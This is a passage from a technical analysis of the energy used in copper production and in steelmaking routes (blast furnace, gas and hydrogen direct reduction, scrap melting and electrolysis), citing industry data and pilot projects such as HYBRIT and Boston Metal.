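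Researchers who expect a steep rise in energy use base their forecasts on the relation between grade and energy. *Environmental Trade-offs from Renewable Energy Adoption in Chile’s Copper Production* (Cepeda-Kato, Zhengyang and Matsubae) projects that Chile's grade will fall from 0.58% in 2023 to 0.50% in 2050, in line with earlier forecasts by Northey and colleagues. Using a curve that Norgate and Jahanshahi published in 2010, it projects that mining and concentrating energy will rise by 22%, compared with 16% under the one-over-grade rule. On this curve, energy varies roughly as grade to the power −1.34, so halving the grade would multiply mine energy by 2.5.

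Philibert and Arndt answer that technology has offset most of the effect. They cite figures from Rötzer and Schmidt (2020):

| Year | Average grade | Energy per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 1.7% | 70 GJ |
| 1970 | 1.3% | 53 GJ |
| 2010 | 0.7% | 69 GJ |

Over eighty years the grade of copper ore fell by more than half, but the energy needed to make copper hardly changed. Philibert and Arndt attribute the steady energy use to the shift from underground mines to open pits, better mining equipment and more efficient electricity generation.

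The two halves of this record differ, though. The rule, applied to the whole figure and assuming no technical progress, gives 92 GJ per tonne for 1970. Actual use was 42% lower, at 53 GJ. Starting from 53 GJ, the rule gives 98 GJ for 2010, and actual use was 30% lower. Technical progress was slower in the second period and the grade fell faster, so energy per tonne rose by 30%.

More efficient power stations also account for some of the progress. These figures appear to be primary energy, so they fall when power stations improve, even if nothing changes at the mine. The use of primary energy also explains much of the gap between 69 GJ and Chile's 23.9 GJ in 2010. Tripling Chile's electricity use to convert it to primary energy raises the national figure to 49 GJ, and foreign smelting and purchased supplies could account for most of the rest.

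Chile's own energy data are the stronger evidence on recent years, because Cochilco measures delivered energy at nearly every mine. They conflict with Philibert and Arndt, showing that energy use per tonne of copper doubled between 2001 and 2024. If the pace since 2010 continued to 2050, energy use would reach about 78 GJ per tonne, even without counting foreign smelting. But Chile has old pits in a desert, and new mines elsewhere could start with shallow ore and nearby water. Energy use also varies widely among Chile's mines. Most state-owned operations have ore grades between 0.5% and 0.8%, yet they use from 20 to 50 GJ per tonne.

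The disagreement over the shape of the curve matters little for the next few decades. Philibert and Arndt expect the world average grade to fall to 0.53% by 2050. For a fall from 0.58%, the rule adds about 3 GJ per tonne and Norgate's steeper curve adds about 4. Pit depth and water could add more than that. The curve would matter much more if industry grew so fast that it used up today's ore. Known reserves, the ore that is profitable to mine now, hold about 1 billion tonnes of copper, enough for 43 years at the 2023 mining rate or about four years at ten times that rate. Reserves have tripled since 1995 through exploration and higher prices, but exploration would have to speed up greatly to keep pace with such growth.

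Electric trucks offer the largest saving that needs no new science. If they use 45% as much energy as diesel trucks, they would save about 7.5 GJ per tonne of copper at an ore grade of 0.6%. Philibert and Arndt also mention electric pulses that shatter rock from within and could cut the electricity for crushing and grinding by up to 80%. That would save more, but the technique is still under development.

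### Projections to 2034

Cochilco forecasts that Chilean copper mining will use 33.2 TWh of electricity in 2034, up from 27.6 TWh in 2025. Electricity use would rise by 20.2% and copper output by 8.3%, so each tonne would take 5.7 MWh instead of 5.1. Concentrators would use 3.0 TWh more and supplying seawater 2.0 TWh more, while leaching would use 0.7 TWh less. By 2034, supplying seawater would take 16% of the total.

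The forecast could easily be too low. It assumes that large concentrators will need only 3% more electricity per tonne of copper by 2034, though the amount they need rose 46% between 2010 and 2024. If it kept rising at the historical pace, concentrators would use about 4 TWh more than forecast. On the other hand, 26% of the projected consumption in 2034 depends on projects that companies may delay or drop.

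The forecast also leaves out most of a possible switch from diesel to electricity. Replacing all the fuel that open pits burned in 2024 would take about 10 TWh of electricity a year at the 45% ratio, which is 30% of the forecast for 2034.

### Scrap and aluminum

About a third of the 27 million tonnes of copper that the world used in 2023 came from scrap. Heating copper to its melting point of 1,085 °C and melting it takes 0.7 GJ per tonne. A furnace that puts a third of its heat into the metal therefore needs about 2 GJ per tonne for clean scrap such as stripped cable. Impure scrap must also go through a refining furnace and an electrolytic cell, which brings the total to about 4 GJ, and circuit boards and other mixed waste take more. Making copper from most scrap takes a tenth or less of the energy needed to make it from ore. Philibert and Arndt expect recycling's share to stay the same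 until demand stops growing.

Aluminum can replace copper in many wires. It has 61% of copper's conductivity and 30% of its density. For the same resistance, an aluminum wire needs 1/0.61 = 1.64 times the cross-section of a copper wire and weighs 1.64 × 0.30 = 0.49 times as much.

Making a tonne of aluminum from ore takes roughly 75 GJ, including 14 MWh of electricity. The half-tonne needed to replace a tonne of copper as a conductor takes 37 GJ, including 6.9 MWh of electricity, compared with 42 GJ and 6.3 MWh for a tonne of copper from 0.6% ore. Aluminum takes less total energy than copper once the copper ore grade falls below about 0.7%, and half as much at 0.3%. Grid operators already use aluminum for most overhead high-voltage lines. It is harder to use in motors, transformers and other machines that have no room for the thicker wire.

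## Steel from ore with coal or gas, and from scrap

Removing the oxygen from iron ore takes most of the energy that goes into making steel from ore. Steelworks do it with coal in a blast furnace or with natural gas in a shaft furnace that makes direct reduced iron. Melting scrap avoids this step. According to worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures* (2026), plants with blast furnaces and oxygen converters made 69.4% of the world's steel in 2025, and electric furnaces made 30.3%.

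worldsteel publishes an average energy intensity for each route. The 2024 figures count electricity as primary energy:

| Route | Scrap in the charge | GJ per tonne of crude steel |
|---|---|---|
| Blast furnace and oxygen converter | about 10% | 23.88 |
| Direct reduction and electric arc furnace | under 30% | 23.30 |
| Scrap in an electric arc furnace | over 70% | 9.84 |
| World average | | 20.95 |

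### The blast furnace route

The route starts with coke, which operators make by heating coal to more than 1,000 °C in sealed ovens for most of a day. Gas and tar boil off and leave hard, porous lumps. Coke holds 30.1 GJ per tonne, according to CTCN's *Energy Reporting Guideline for Thailand Iron & Steel Industries*, a handbook from a United Nations technology network. An efficient blast furnace uses roughly 360 kg of coke per tonne of iron, plus 140 kg of powdered coal blown in near the bottom. With the 17% allowance for oven losses that RITE uses, making the coke takes another 0.17 × 0.36 × 30.1 = 1.8 GJ per tonne of iron. Some plants have no ovens and buy their coke, as worldsteel (2016) notes, and a figure that counts only the energy in that coke omits these losses.

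Fine ore would block the gas flow through the blast furnace, so a sinter plant first turns it into lumps. A moving grate carries a bed of ore, limestone and coke dust under a burner, which ignites the coke dust, and the heat fuses the ore grains together. Making a tonne of sinter takes about 1.7 GJ, nearly all of it from coke dust. A tonne of iron needs about 1.2 tonnes of sinter, with pellets and lump ore supplying the rest of the ore, so sintering takes about 2 GJ per tonne of iron.

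The blast furnace receives coke and ore in alternating layers from the top. Near the bottom, air heated to about 1,200 °C burns the coke:

2 C + O₂ → 2 CO

The carbon monoxide rises through the charge and takes oxygen from the ore in three stages:

3 Fe₂O₃ + CO → 2 Fe₃O₄ + CO₂

Fe₃O₄ + CO → 3 FeO + CO₂

FeO + CO → Fe + CO₂

Lower down, where the charge is hottest, carbon also removes oxygen directly (FeO + C → Fe + CO), which absorbs a lot of heat. The iron dissolves 4 to 5% carbon, melts, and collects at the bottom under a layer of slag.

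Coal therefore supplies both the heat and the reductant, the substance that removes the oxygen. Where the ore has melted, coke is the only solid left, and it carries the weight of the charge above while leaving gaps for gas to rise and liquid to drain. Powdered coal, natural gas and hydrogen can replace some of the coke as reductant and fuel, but they cannot support the charge, so even the best furnaces need 250 to 300 kg of coke per tonne of iron.

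Removing the oxygen from the ore would take only 161 kg of carbon per tonne of iron if all the carbon left as carbon dioxide. An efficient blast furnace takes in about 425 kg. Much of the difference leaves as carbon monoxide, and chemical equilibrium makes some of this unavoidable. At 900 °C, carbon monoxide stops reducing FeO once its share of the mixture with carbon dioxide falls to about two-thirds. The gas that leaves the top is therefore still a fuel, containing about 5.5 GJ per tonne of iron.

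The furnace's energy use per tonne of iron is the sum of the coke, the injected coal, the gas burned to heat the air, and the fuel that drives the blowers, minus the gas that comes out of the top:

10.8 + 4.2 + 2.0 + 0.7 − 5.5 = 12.2 GJ

Fruehan and colleagues reported a somewhat higher figure of 13 to 14 GJ in 2000. Their minimum with realistic ore and coke was 10.4 GJ, so an efficient furnace could save at most another 15%.

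In the converter, a lance blows oxygen onto the liquid iron and burns off most of the dissolved carbon. This takes no fuel, and the heat it releases can melt 290 kg of scrap per tonne of iron. Most plants use much less, and scrap averages about 10% of the charge. Every 100 kg of iron replaced with scrap saves about 1.6 GJ. The converter also gives off carbon monoxide, and a plant that collects it recovers about 0.7 GJ per tonne of steel.

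Casters then pour the steel through a water-cooled mold, and it comes out as a continuous solid strand. According to worldsteel's 2026 figures, 97.4% of the world's steel was cast this way in 2025, though only 55.5% of Ukraine's was. The older method, casting separate ingots, requires an extra round of reheating and rolling.

The table below adds up the energy used along the route for an efficient plant that uses 0.95 tonnes of iron per tonne of steel. The entries are estimates from typical operating figures, with electricity counted as delivered.

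| Step | GJ per tonne of crude steel |
|---|---|
| Coke oven losses | 1.7 |
| Sintering | 1.9 |
| Blast furnace, after credit for its gas | 11.6 |
| Oxygen converter, after credit for its gas | −0.5 |
| Ladle treatment and casting | 0.2 |
| Total | 14.9 |

The credits assume that every GJ of gas replaces a GJ of some other fuel. That holds when the gas heats coke ovens or reheats slabs. worldsteel estimates that up to 75% of the energy in a plant's coking coal goes into the blast furnace, while the rest heats the coke ovens and sinter plant or replaces fuel in later steps. But a steelworks needs a limited amount of heat, and it usually burns the surplus gas in a power station. The efficient plant has about 3.3 GJ of furnace and converter gas left after heating the air and driving the blowers. A 37% efficient power station would turn this into 1.2 GJ of electricity and lose the other 2.1 GJ.

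### Direct reduction with natural gas

A direct reduction plant first turns natural gas into carbon monoxide and hydrogen by reacting it with steam and carbon dioxide over a catalyst:

CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3 H₂

CH₄ + CO₂ → 2 CO + 2 H₂

The mixture enters a shaft furnace at 800 to 1,000 °C and rises through a slowly descending column of ore pellets. Both gases remove oxygen:

Fe₂O₃ + 3 CO → 2 Fe + 3 CO₂

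Fe₂O₃ + 3 H₂ → 2 Fe + 3 H₂O

The pellets never melt, so the furnace needs no coke to hold them up. Because hydrogen already does much of the reduction, engineers can adapt the process to run on hydrogen alone. The gas leaving the top of the furnace still contains unused carbon monoxide and hydrogen. The plant recycles most of it and burns the rest for heat, so there is no surplus to credit. A modern plant uses about 10 GJ (280 cubic meters) of natural gas and roughly 100 kWh of electricity per tonne of iron. The reaction itself needs 7.4 GJ.

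An electric arc furnace then melts the iron. This takes about 500 kWh of electricity per tonne of steel, more than melting scrap does, because the furnace must also finish removing the oxygen and melt the ore's other minerals into slag. Direct reduction leaves those minerals in the iron, whereas a blast furnace removes them, so direct reduction plants buy the richest pellets available. Charging the iron while it is still hot saves around 100 kWh per tonne.

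An efficient plant charged with 70% direct reduced iron and 30% scrap uses about 12 GJ per tonne of steel, including about 1 GJ for firing the pellets. Without scrap it would use about 17 GJ, almost the same as a blast furnace plant without scrap, so total energy use gives little reason to prefer either route. However, direct reduction uses gas instead of coal and needs more electricity.

### Melting scrap

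An electric arc furnace is a lined steel vessel with graphite electrodes that reach down through its roof. Operators load scrap, lower the electrodes and strike an arc, which melts the metal in under an hour. Many furnaces also use gas burners, and blow in oxygen and powdered carbon to make the slag foam. The foam surrounds the arc, so more of its heat goes into the metal. A smaller ladle furnace then adjusts the composition and temperature.

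Heating and melting pure iron takes 1.27 GJ (353 kWh) per tonne. Nippon Steel & Sumikin Research Institute's *Benchmarking Tool for Steel Plant With EAF* (2018) reports that nine arc furnaces in Thailand used 360 to 550 kWh of electricity per tonne in 2016, averaging 412, and that ladle furnaces averaged another 45. The best arc furnaces are close to 353 kWh only because burners and carbon supply part of the heat. Counting all energy sources, arc furnaces in Fruehan and colleagues' survey used 2.1 to 2.4 GJ per tonne, so a little over half of it ended up in the steel. Most of the rest escapes in the exhaust gas, the slag and the water that cools the furnace walls.

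For the whole site, however, the same Thai plants averaged 9.26 GJ per tonne, close to the world figure of 9.84 GJ.

### Converting the averages to delivered energy

Much of the gap between 412 kWh (1.5 GJ) and 9.26 GJ comes from counting primary energy. CTCN's handbook counts each MWh of electricity as 9.8 GJ of primary energy, a factor it takes from ISO 14404, an international standard for steel plants. ISO's *Calculation method of carbon dioxide emission intensity from iron and steel production* (2024) states that the standard follows worldsteel's data guide. The 2024 edition revised the default emission factors, so the current energy factor may also differ a little from 9.8.

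The association's carbon dioxide figures support a factor of about this size. It reports that electricity supplies 50 to 70% of the energy in the scrap route. If it counted electricity as delivered, at 3.6 GJ per MWh, even half of the route's 9.84 GJ would be 1,370 kWh, three times what the arc and ladle furnaces use. At the handbook's 0.504 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, generating that electricity would emit 0.69 tonnes. The association reports 0.69 tonnes for the entire route, which would leave nothing for the coal and gas.

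With electricity at 60% of the total, the conversion for scrap is:

0.60 × 9.84 / 9.8 = 0.60 MWh of electricity, or 2.2 GJ

0.40 × 9.84 = 3.9 GJ of fuel and other inputs

These total 6.1 GJ of delivered energy. The table uses the same method for the other routes, taking the midpoint of the association's range for electricity's share.

| Route | Published, GJ | Electricity, MWh | Fuel and other inputs, GJ | Delivered total, GJ |
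|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blast furnace | 23.88 | 0.30 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| Direct reduction | 23.30 | 0.77 | 15.7 | 18.5 |
| Scrap | 9.84 | 0.60 | 3.9 | 6.1 |

Direct reduction uses about as much energy as the blast furnace in the published averages, but 3.5 GJ less in delivered energy, partly because it uses a larger share of scrap. The delivered-energy totals assume that the electricity shares are shares of primary energy. If they are shares of delivered energy instead, the totals fall by about 1 GJ for scrap, 2 GJ for the blast furnace and almost 4 GJ for direct reduction.

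The direct reduction figure is also the least certain. No one collects data on how much steel the world makes this way, so worldsteel divides the energy by an estimated tonnage. The result rose from 22.25 GJ in 2022 to 23.30 GJ in 2024, while the blast furnace figure hardly moved. The rise more likely came from a change in the estimate or in which plants reported than from a sudden loss of efficiency. Some producers, especially in India, make direct reduced iron with coal in rotary kilns, which use far more energy than gas-fired shaft furnaces.

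### Rolling and finishing

Cast steel leaves the caster as slabs, blooms or billets. Mills reheat them to about 1,200 °C and roll them into plate, beams, bars or coiled sheet. In the Thai survey, reheating took an average of 1.44 GJ per tonne, including the fuel burned while a mill stood idle. During steady running, it took 1.35 GJ for steel that went in cold and 0.95 GJ for steel still hot from the caster. The rolls' motors add roughly 100 kWh (0.36 GJ) per tonne. An efficient hot mill therefore uses about 1.7 GJ per tonne, compared with the 2.0 to 2.4 GJ that Fruehan and colleagues found.

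Car bodies and appliances need thinner, smoother sheet, so mills roll the steel again without heating it. This cold rolling takes 1.0 to 1.4 GJ, and annealing the sheet to soften it and coating it with zinc add roughly 1 GJ.

Adding these figures to the worldsteel averages would usually count some energy twice, because worldsteel includes the rolling and galvanizing lines that a site operates, even though it reports energy per tonne of crude steel. It estimates that this adds 5 to 20% noise to comparisons between sites, and since 2024 it has let members report energy within a narrower boundary that stops at crude steel. Rolling energy should be added only to figures that exclude it, such as the 14.9 GJ estimated above.

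Trimming losses need a separate correction. If 90% of the crude steel ends up in the product, a tonne of hot-rolled steel from the efficient blast furnace plant takes (14.9 + 1.7) / 0.90 = 18.4 GJ. Some of this energy can be recovered because the trimmings go back to the converter or arc furnace as scrap.

### Best practice and the minimum

The table compares efficient plants, including hot rolling, with the converted worldsteel averages. The minimum for the blast furnace route is the 8.6 GJ needed to make liquid iron from pure ore. The minimum for direct reduction assumes 30% scrap.

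| Route | Thermodynamic minimum, GJ | Efficient plant, GJ | worldsteel average as delivered, GJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast furnace | 8.6 | 17 | 22 |
| Direct reduction, 30% scrap | 6.4 | 14 | 18.5 |
| Scrap | 1.3 | 4.5 | 6 |

An efficient plant uses about a quarter less energy than the average plant, but the average plant could probably save less than that, since many sites in the average also run cold mills and coating lines. Even an efficient plant making steel from ore uses about twice the minimum energy. Most of the excess comes from baking coke, fusing ore, reheating steel that has cooled, and burning surplus gas for electricity, rather than from the blast furnace reactions.

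Energy use varies much more among scrap plants than the averages suggest. The nine Thai sites used between 5.2 and 15.4 GJ of primary energy per tonne. Part of that range must come from what each site makes, since a plant that sells billets doesn't use energy for rolling. Definitions of the scrap route also differ. RITE counts a furnace only if all of its iron comes from scrap, whereas worldsteel accepts anything above 70%.

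### Why the world average has not fallen

In the 1960s, steelmakers used about 50 GJ per tonne of steel. By 2007 the average was 20.10 GJ, and it has shown no lasting decline since. It was 19.53 GJ in 2018, 21.30 GJ in 2023 and 20.95 GJ in 2024.

Much of the recent rise in energy use per tonne comes from including direct reduction, which began with the 2021 figure according to worldsteel's *Sustainability Indicators 2024 report* (2024). Weighting the 2024 blast furnace and scrap figures by the 2025 shares of oxygen and electric steel gives 19.6 GJ. Calculated this way, without direct reduction, energy use per tonne probably fell by about 2% between 2007 and 2024.

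The mix of routes also changed as China's share of world steel output grew from 47% in 2012 to 54% in 2022. In 2025, China made 89.4% of its steel in oxygen converters, compared with 48% in the rest of the world. With that difference, a seven-point rise in China's share raises the world's average energy use by 0.2 to 0.4 GJ per tonne. By contrast, the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) projected in 2016 that energy use per tonne of American steel would fall by 27% by 2040, with much of the fall due to a shift from ore to scrap.

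The sample is too small to show whether plants themselves have improved. The roughly 200 sites that supply the energy data make only a little over 22% of the world's steel, and worldsteel cannot independently verify what they submit. The figures for each route changed little between 2021 and 2024, falling from 24.13 to 23.88 GJ for the blast furnace and from 10.00 to 9.84 GJ for scrap. Differences this small could come from a few sites joining or leaving the sample.

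Steelmakers also have less energy left to save. They have already replaced nearly all their ingot casting with continuous casting, and the best blast furnaces are within 15% of their practical minimum energy use.

### What decides the route

The route depends mainly on which raw materials are cheap nearby. The Middle East has cheap natural gas and made 95.5% of its steel in electric furnaces in 2025, much of it from direct reduced iron. The United States has a large supply of scrap from old cars, machines and buildings, and made 71.3% of its steel in electric furnaces. China built most of its steelworks quickly, when it had plenty of coal and little scrap.

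National averages are therefore a poor measure of how well a country runs its plants. Global Efficiency Intelligence's *Steel Climate Impact 2025* (2025) finds the lowest carbon dioxide emissions per tonne of steel in Italy, Mexico, the United States and Türkiye, and attributes them to the very high share of steel those countries make in scrap-fed arc furnaces.

Copper contamination and short supply limit the use of scrap. Copper from wiring and motors stays in the steel when scrap melts, because it is harder to oxidize than iron, and too much of it causes cracks during hot rolling. Mills that make sheet for car bodies dilute the copper with pig iron or direct reduced iron. A fast-growing economy has too little scrap to meet its demand for steel.

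A large blast furnace makes 3 to 4 million tonnes of iron a year, runs day and night for 15 years or more between relinings, and needs coke ovens and a sinter plant beside it. An arc furnace makes around a million tonnes a year and can stop and start within hours. A small new industrial base could therefore begin with arc furnaces and one gas-fired shaft furnace, but it would need about 0.8 MWh of electricity per tonne of steel made from ore, compared with about 0.3 MWh for the blast furnace route.

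## Steel from ore with hydrogen or electricity

An industrial base that runs on solar panels has to remove the oxygen from iron ore with electricity instead of coal or gas. It can split water and send the hydrogen through a shaft furnace, or pass a current through the ore so that iron collects at one electrode and oxygen at the other. Either way, a tonne of steel takes about 4 MWh of electricity, roughly five times as much as direct reduction with natural gas.

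### From water to steel

The hydrogen route starts with an electrolyzer, which splits water with an electric current:

2 H₂O → 2 H₂ + O₂

Making a kilogram of hydrogen takes 26,600 ampere-hours of charge, so the cell uses 26.6 kWh per kilogram for each volt across it. A cell that receives no heat from outside needs at least 1.48 volts, or 39.4 kWh per kilogram. Commercial cells run at 1.8 to 2.0 volts to make hydrogen at a useful rate, and the rectifiers and pumps add a few kWh. The whole plant uses about 50 to 55 kWh per kilogram.

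A heater then brings the hydrogen to about 900 °C. Reducing hematite with hydrogen absorbs 0.9 GJ per tonne of iron, whereas reducing it with carbon monoxide releases about 0.2 GJ. The iron also carries about 0.5 GJ out of the furnace if it leaves at 800 °C. The hot gas has to supply both the heat absorbed and the heat carried out, a total of about 0.4 MWh per tonne, and losses raise the heater's electricity use to about 0.5 MWh. Burning hydrogen to heat the gas would take about 0.8 MWh of electricity, because some is lost in making the hydrogen.

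In the shaft furnace, hydrogen takes the oxygen from the ore pellets and leaves as steam. Each mole of hematite needs three moles of hydrogen, which weigh 6.05 grams, and yields 111.7 grams of iron, so a tonne of iron takes 54 kg of hydrogen. More than that has to flow through the furnace, because at 900 °C hydrogen stops reducing FeO once steam makes up nearly 40% of the gas. At least 95 kg must enter for every 54 kg that reacts. The plant condenses the steam out of the gas leaving the top and recycles the unused hydrogen, so consumption stays close to 54 kg, apart from leaks.

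The arc furnace then uses about 0.5 MWh per tonne, as in the gas route, or 0.1 MWh less if the iron goes in hot. Iron from a gas-fired shaft contains about 2% carbon, which burns in the arc furnace and adds heat. Iron reduced with pure hydrogen contains no carbon, so operators add it separately.

### Electricity per tonne

The table adds up these steps for steel made entirely from ore, with electrolyzers that use 50 kWh per kilogram.

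| Step | MWh per tonne of steel |
|---|---|
| Electrolysis, 54 kg of hydrogen | 2.7 |
| Heating the hydrogen | 0.5 |
| Blowers and pumps | 0.1 |
| Arc furnace | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.8 |

If the electrolyzers use 55 kWh per kilogram of hydrogen, the total is 4.1 MWh per tonne of steel. Vogl, Åhman and Nilsson (2018), in *Assessment of hydrogen direct reduction for fossil-free steelmaking*, calculated 3.48 MWh per tonne of liquid steel for a hypothetical plant. The balance above is within 0.1 MWh of this if the electrolyzers use 45 kWh per kilogram and the iron enters the arc furnace hot. Few electrolyzer plants use that little electricity once pumps and rectifiers are included, so 3.5 MWh is a good target, but 4 MWh is a safer assumption for a plant built now.

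The 3.8 MWh is 13.7 GJ of delivered energy. Firing the pellets adds about 1.4 GJ, for a total of 15 GJ, the same as an efficient blast furnace plant uses before rolling. But more than 90% of the hydrogen plant's energy is electricity, so its total primary energy is 39 GJ, counting 9.8 GJ per MWh. Mixing in 30% scrap lowers the electricity needed to about 2.8 MWh per tonne.

Published totals sometimes add the energy in hydrogen to electricity. Systemiq and the Energy Transitions Commission's *Molten Oxide Electrolysis and Electrowinning* (2026), a briefing from a consultancy and an industry coalition, gives 15 GJ per tonne for the hydrogen route, of which 9 GJ is hydrogen and 6 GJ is electricity. If the 9 GJ is the electricity used by the electrolyzers, the route takes 4.2 MWh of electricity per tonne. If it is the energy in the hydrogen itself, the electrolyzers need at least 11 GJ, and the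 total is close to 5 MWh.

### What the HYBRIT pilot measured

HYBRIT is a joint venture of the Swedish steelmaker SSAB, the mining company LKAB and the power company Vattenfall. It ran a pilot plant in Luleå, in northern Sweden, from 2020. HYBRIT's *Fossil-free steel production ready for industrialisation* (2024) reports 61 weeks of tests, three-quarters of them on pure hydrogen, and more than 5,000 tonnes of iron made without fossil fuel, an average of about 0.65 tonnes an hour over the hydrogen weeks.

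The hydrogen removed the oxygen from 98 to 99% of the iron. Gas-fired shafts typically reach about 94%, and the arc furnace has to reduce the rest or lose it to the slag. Reducing the extra 4 or 5% in the arc furnace would take about 35 kWh per tonne. The pellets also survived repeated drops of 10 and 30 meters better than pellets reduced with natural gas, and they aged very slowly. Ordinary direct reduced iron can react with air and moisture and heat up, which makes it awkward to ship. Iron that keeps well can be made where electricity is cheap and shipped to an arc furnace elsewhere.

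HYBRIT and the research institute Swerim ran more than 400 trial melts in a 10-tonne arc furnace and made over 1,000 tonnes of steel. They compared adding carbon from natural gas in the shaft with adding a little charcoal-like biocarbon in the arc furnace, and the biocarbon option had the best overall efficiency. They also tried heating the hydrogen with electric heaters, with gas-fired heaters and by burning some of it with oxygen to heat the rest.

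The report gives no electricity use per tonne of iron, so it doesn't show whether 3.5 or 4.1 MWh is closer to the truth. It rates the electrolyzers at about 4.5 MW for 910 cubic meters (82 kg) of hydrogen an hour, or 55 kWh per kilogram. The report calls the 4.5 MW an output, but 82 kg of hydrogen an hour carries only 3.2 MW, so 4.5 MW must be the electricity going in. Because this is a rating, the electrolyzers' actual use could have been somewhat higher or lower.

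### The first commercial plants

The largest hydrogen steelworks under construction in Europe is at Boden, also in northern Sweden. The company building it, Stegra (formerly H2 Green Steel), originally planned to start production in 2024 and reach five million tonnes of steel a year by 2030, according to Britské listy's *Švédský výrobce nízkouhlíkové oceli Stegra shromažďuje 1,4 miliardy eur na novou továrnu* (2026). The first phase would make 2.5 million tonnes a year.

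El Español's *Suecia busca liderar la industria del hidrógeno* (2026) gives the planned hydrogen capacity as 740 MW. At 55 kWh per kilogram, electrolyzers of that size would make 13.5 tonnes of hydrogen an hour, enough for about 250 tonnes of iron, which is nearly 400 times the pilot's average rate. In 8,000 hours they would make enough hydrogen for 2.0 million tonnes of iron, so about a fifth of the metal in 2.5 million tonnes of steel would have to be scrap or purchased iron.

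In April 2026, Stegra agreed in principle on €1.4 billion of new financing, which it said would fully fund the plant's completion (Stegra, 2026). Its chief executive expected at the time to finish the plant in 18 to 24 months. The round, led by Wallenberg Investments, closed in June. By the end of September, a review by the board and outside advisers had found that finishing the plant would cost much more than the company had assumed in June (Haas, 2026, *Stegra seeks additional capital, appoints new ceo*).

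Estimates of the gap have grown since then. SteelOrbis' *Stegra needs at least $2 billion in additional financing* cites a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, and Stegra declined to confirm the amount. Omni's *Exledamot om Stegra* reports a figure of about 30 billion kronor (over $3 billion) from the newspaper Dagens Industri. It also quotes a former board member who estimates that 65% of the plant has been built. The Swedish government hired the advisory firm Greenhill to review Stegra's finances, and the work began on 27 November, according to Silva (2026) in *Sweden to review potential additional government support for Stegra*.

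Stegra blames inflation and the expense of speeding up construction again after a slowdown that followed a shortage of money. These problems are not evidence against the chemistry, but they mean the electricity use of a full-size plant will probably not be measured until 2028 or later.

HYBRIT's commercial plant is at an earlier stage. LKAB received a permit in June 2026 to build a hydrogen-fed iron plant at its Malmberget site in Gällivare (Reuters, *Swedish mining group LKAB gets permit for fossil-free iron sponge plant*, 2026). The timeline in Hyllander's *HYBRIT pilot scale* (2025) puts industrial demonstration there at around 2028.

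### Molten oxide electrolysis

Boston Metal, a company that grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wants to skip hydrogen altogether. Its cell dissolves iron ore in a bath of other molten oxides at about 1,600 °C and passes a direct current through it. Lambotte (2023), in *Carbon-free Iron for a Sustainable future*, gives the reactions:

Cathode (negative electrode): 2 Fe³⁺ + 6 e⁻ → 2 Fe

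Anode (positive electrode): 3 O²⁻ → 1½ O₂ + 6 e⁻

Liquid iron collects at the cathode, and workers tap it periodically. Each iron atom takes up three electrons, so a tonne of iron requires 1.44 million ampere-hours of charge, and each volt across the cell adds 1.44 MWh per tonne.

Making liquid iron from pure ore takes 8.6 GJ per tonne, and the oxygen carries off another 0.7 GJ if it leaves at 1,600 °C. The total, 9.3 GJ or 2.6 MWh, corresponds to a minimum cell voltage of 1.8 volts. Systemiq and the Energy Transitions Commission assume 4 MWh per tonne of steel for a commercial plant. If all of the current makes iron, that is 2.8 volts, which leaves 1 volt above the minimum to drive the reactions and push the current through the bath. The energy from this extra voltage becomes heat, which replaces the heat the cell loses through its walls.

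Some of the current makes no iron, because dissolved iron can pick up one electron at the cathode, drift to the anode and lose it there. If a tenth of the current were lost this way, the cell would have to run at 2.5 volts or less to stay within 4 MWh per tonne of iron.

The 4 MWh figure is an assumption, and existing cells are too small to test it, because a small cell loses far more heat per tonne than a large one. In the project that Lambotte describes, partly funded by the U.S. Department of Energy, a pilot cell made 10 kg of iron. The final target was 100 kg in a week-long run. Boston Metal tried twice and fell short on both weight and duration, though the second run went better.

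The company has since started a larger cell in Woburn, Massachusetts. It has 10 anodes and makes roughly a ton of iron a month, according to Canary Media's *Boston Metal forges path to commercialization for green steel process*. That output takes about 2,000 amperes. Making a million tonnes a year would take 164 million amperes, or about 330 cells running at 500,000 amperes each, the current of a large aluminum cell.

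The anode is the part most likely to wear out. A carbon anode would burn in the oxygen and release carbon dioxide, and most metals corrode quickly in molten oxide. In 2013 Donald Sadoway's team at MIT described a chromium-iron alloy anode that forms a protective oxide layer. Foundry Management & Technology's *Efficient, Scalable Steelmaking Without Carbon* repeats the company's claim that the Woburn cell proves its anode can withstand the heat and corrosion. A steel plant would need anodes that last for months or years, and only long runs can show whether they do.

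Boston Metal's schedule has already slipped. Its *Molten Oxide Electrolysis technology breakthrough proves scalability for efficient steel decarbonization* (2025) announced a first demonstration plant for 2026, while the foundry magazine expects one by 2027. For now the company is putting niobium ahead of steel, because this alloying metal, unlike iron, sells for enough to pay for small cells.

### Low-temperature electrowinning

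Electrowinning deposits solid iron from a watery solution, much as copper plants deposit copper. In one version, fine particles of ore float in a hot, concentrated solution of sodium hydroxide:

Cathode: Fe₂O₃ + 3 H₂O + 6 e⁻ → 2 Fe + 6 OH⁻

Anode: 6 OH⁻ → 1½ O₂ + 3 H₂O + 6 e⁻

Electrolysis of iron ore in an alkaline solution needs at least 6.6 GJ per tonne of iron, or 1.28 volts. The anode reaction is the same one that makes oxygen in an alkaline water electrolyzer, so it needs a similar voltage above the minimum. A cell at 1.7 to 2.0 volts would use 2.4 to 2.9 MWh per tonne of iron. Some of the current goes into making hydrogen instead of iron. If a tenth of the current is lost this way and melting the iron takes 0.5 MWh, the total is 3.2 to 3.7 MWh per tonne of steel. Systemiq and the Energy Transitions Commission assume 4.2 MWh, which is cautious compared with this estimate but leaves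 room for the energy used to prepare the ore and clean the solution.

The largest project in the survey is Volteron, a European plant that would run at about 110 °C and make 40,000 to 80,000 tonnes a year from 2027. The American company Electra dissolves ore in acid and plates out iron that is about 99% pure. Element Zero works at 250 to 300 °C. The smaller pilots are designed to make only 300 to 500 tonnes a year.

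Because the cells run cool, their parts should last longer than the anodes in a molten bath. Keeping the solution clean is probably harder, since silica and alumina from the ore partly dissolve in the hot sodium hydroxide and build up. The cells also take a lot of space. At 1,000 amperes per square meter, a plant making a million tonnes a year would need 164,000 square meters of cathode.

### Choosing between the routes

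The table gives the electricity needed to make a million tonnes of steel a year from ore, without scrap. The gas row uses the 0.8 MWh per tonne given earlier for direct reduction.

| Route | MWh per tonne | TWh a year | Average power, MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 3.8 | 3.8 | 430 |
| Molten oxide electrolysis (assumed) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 460 |
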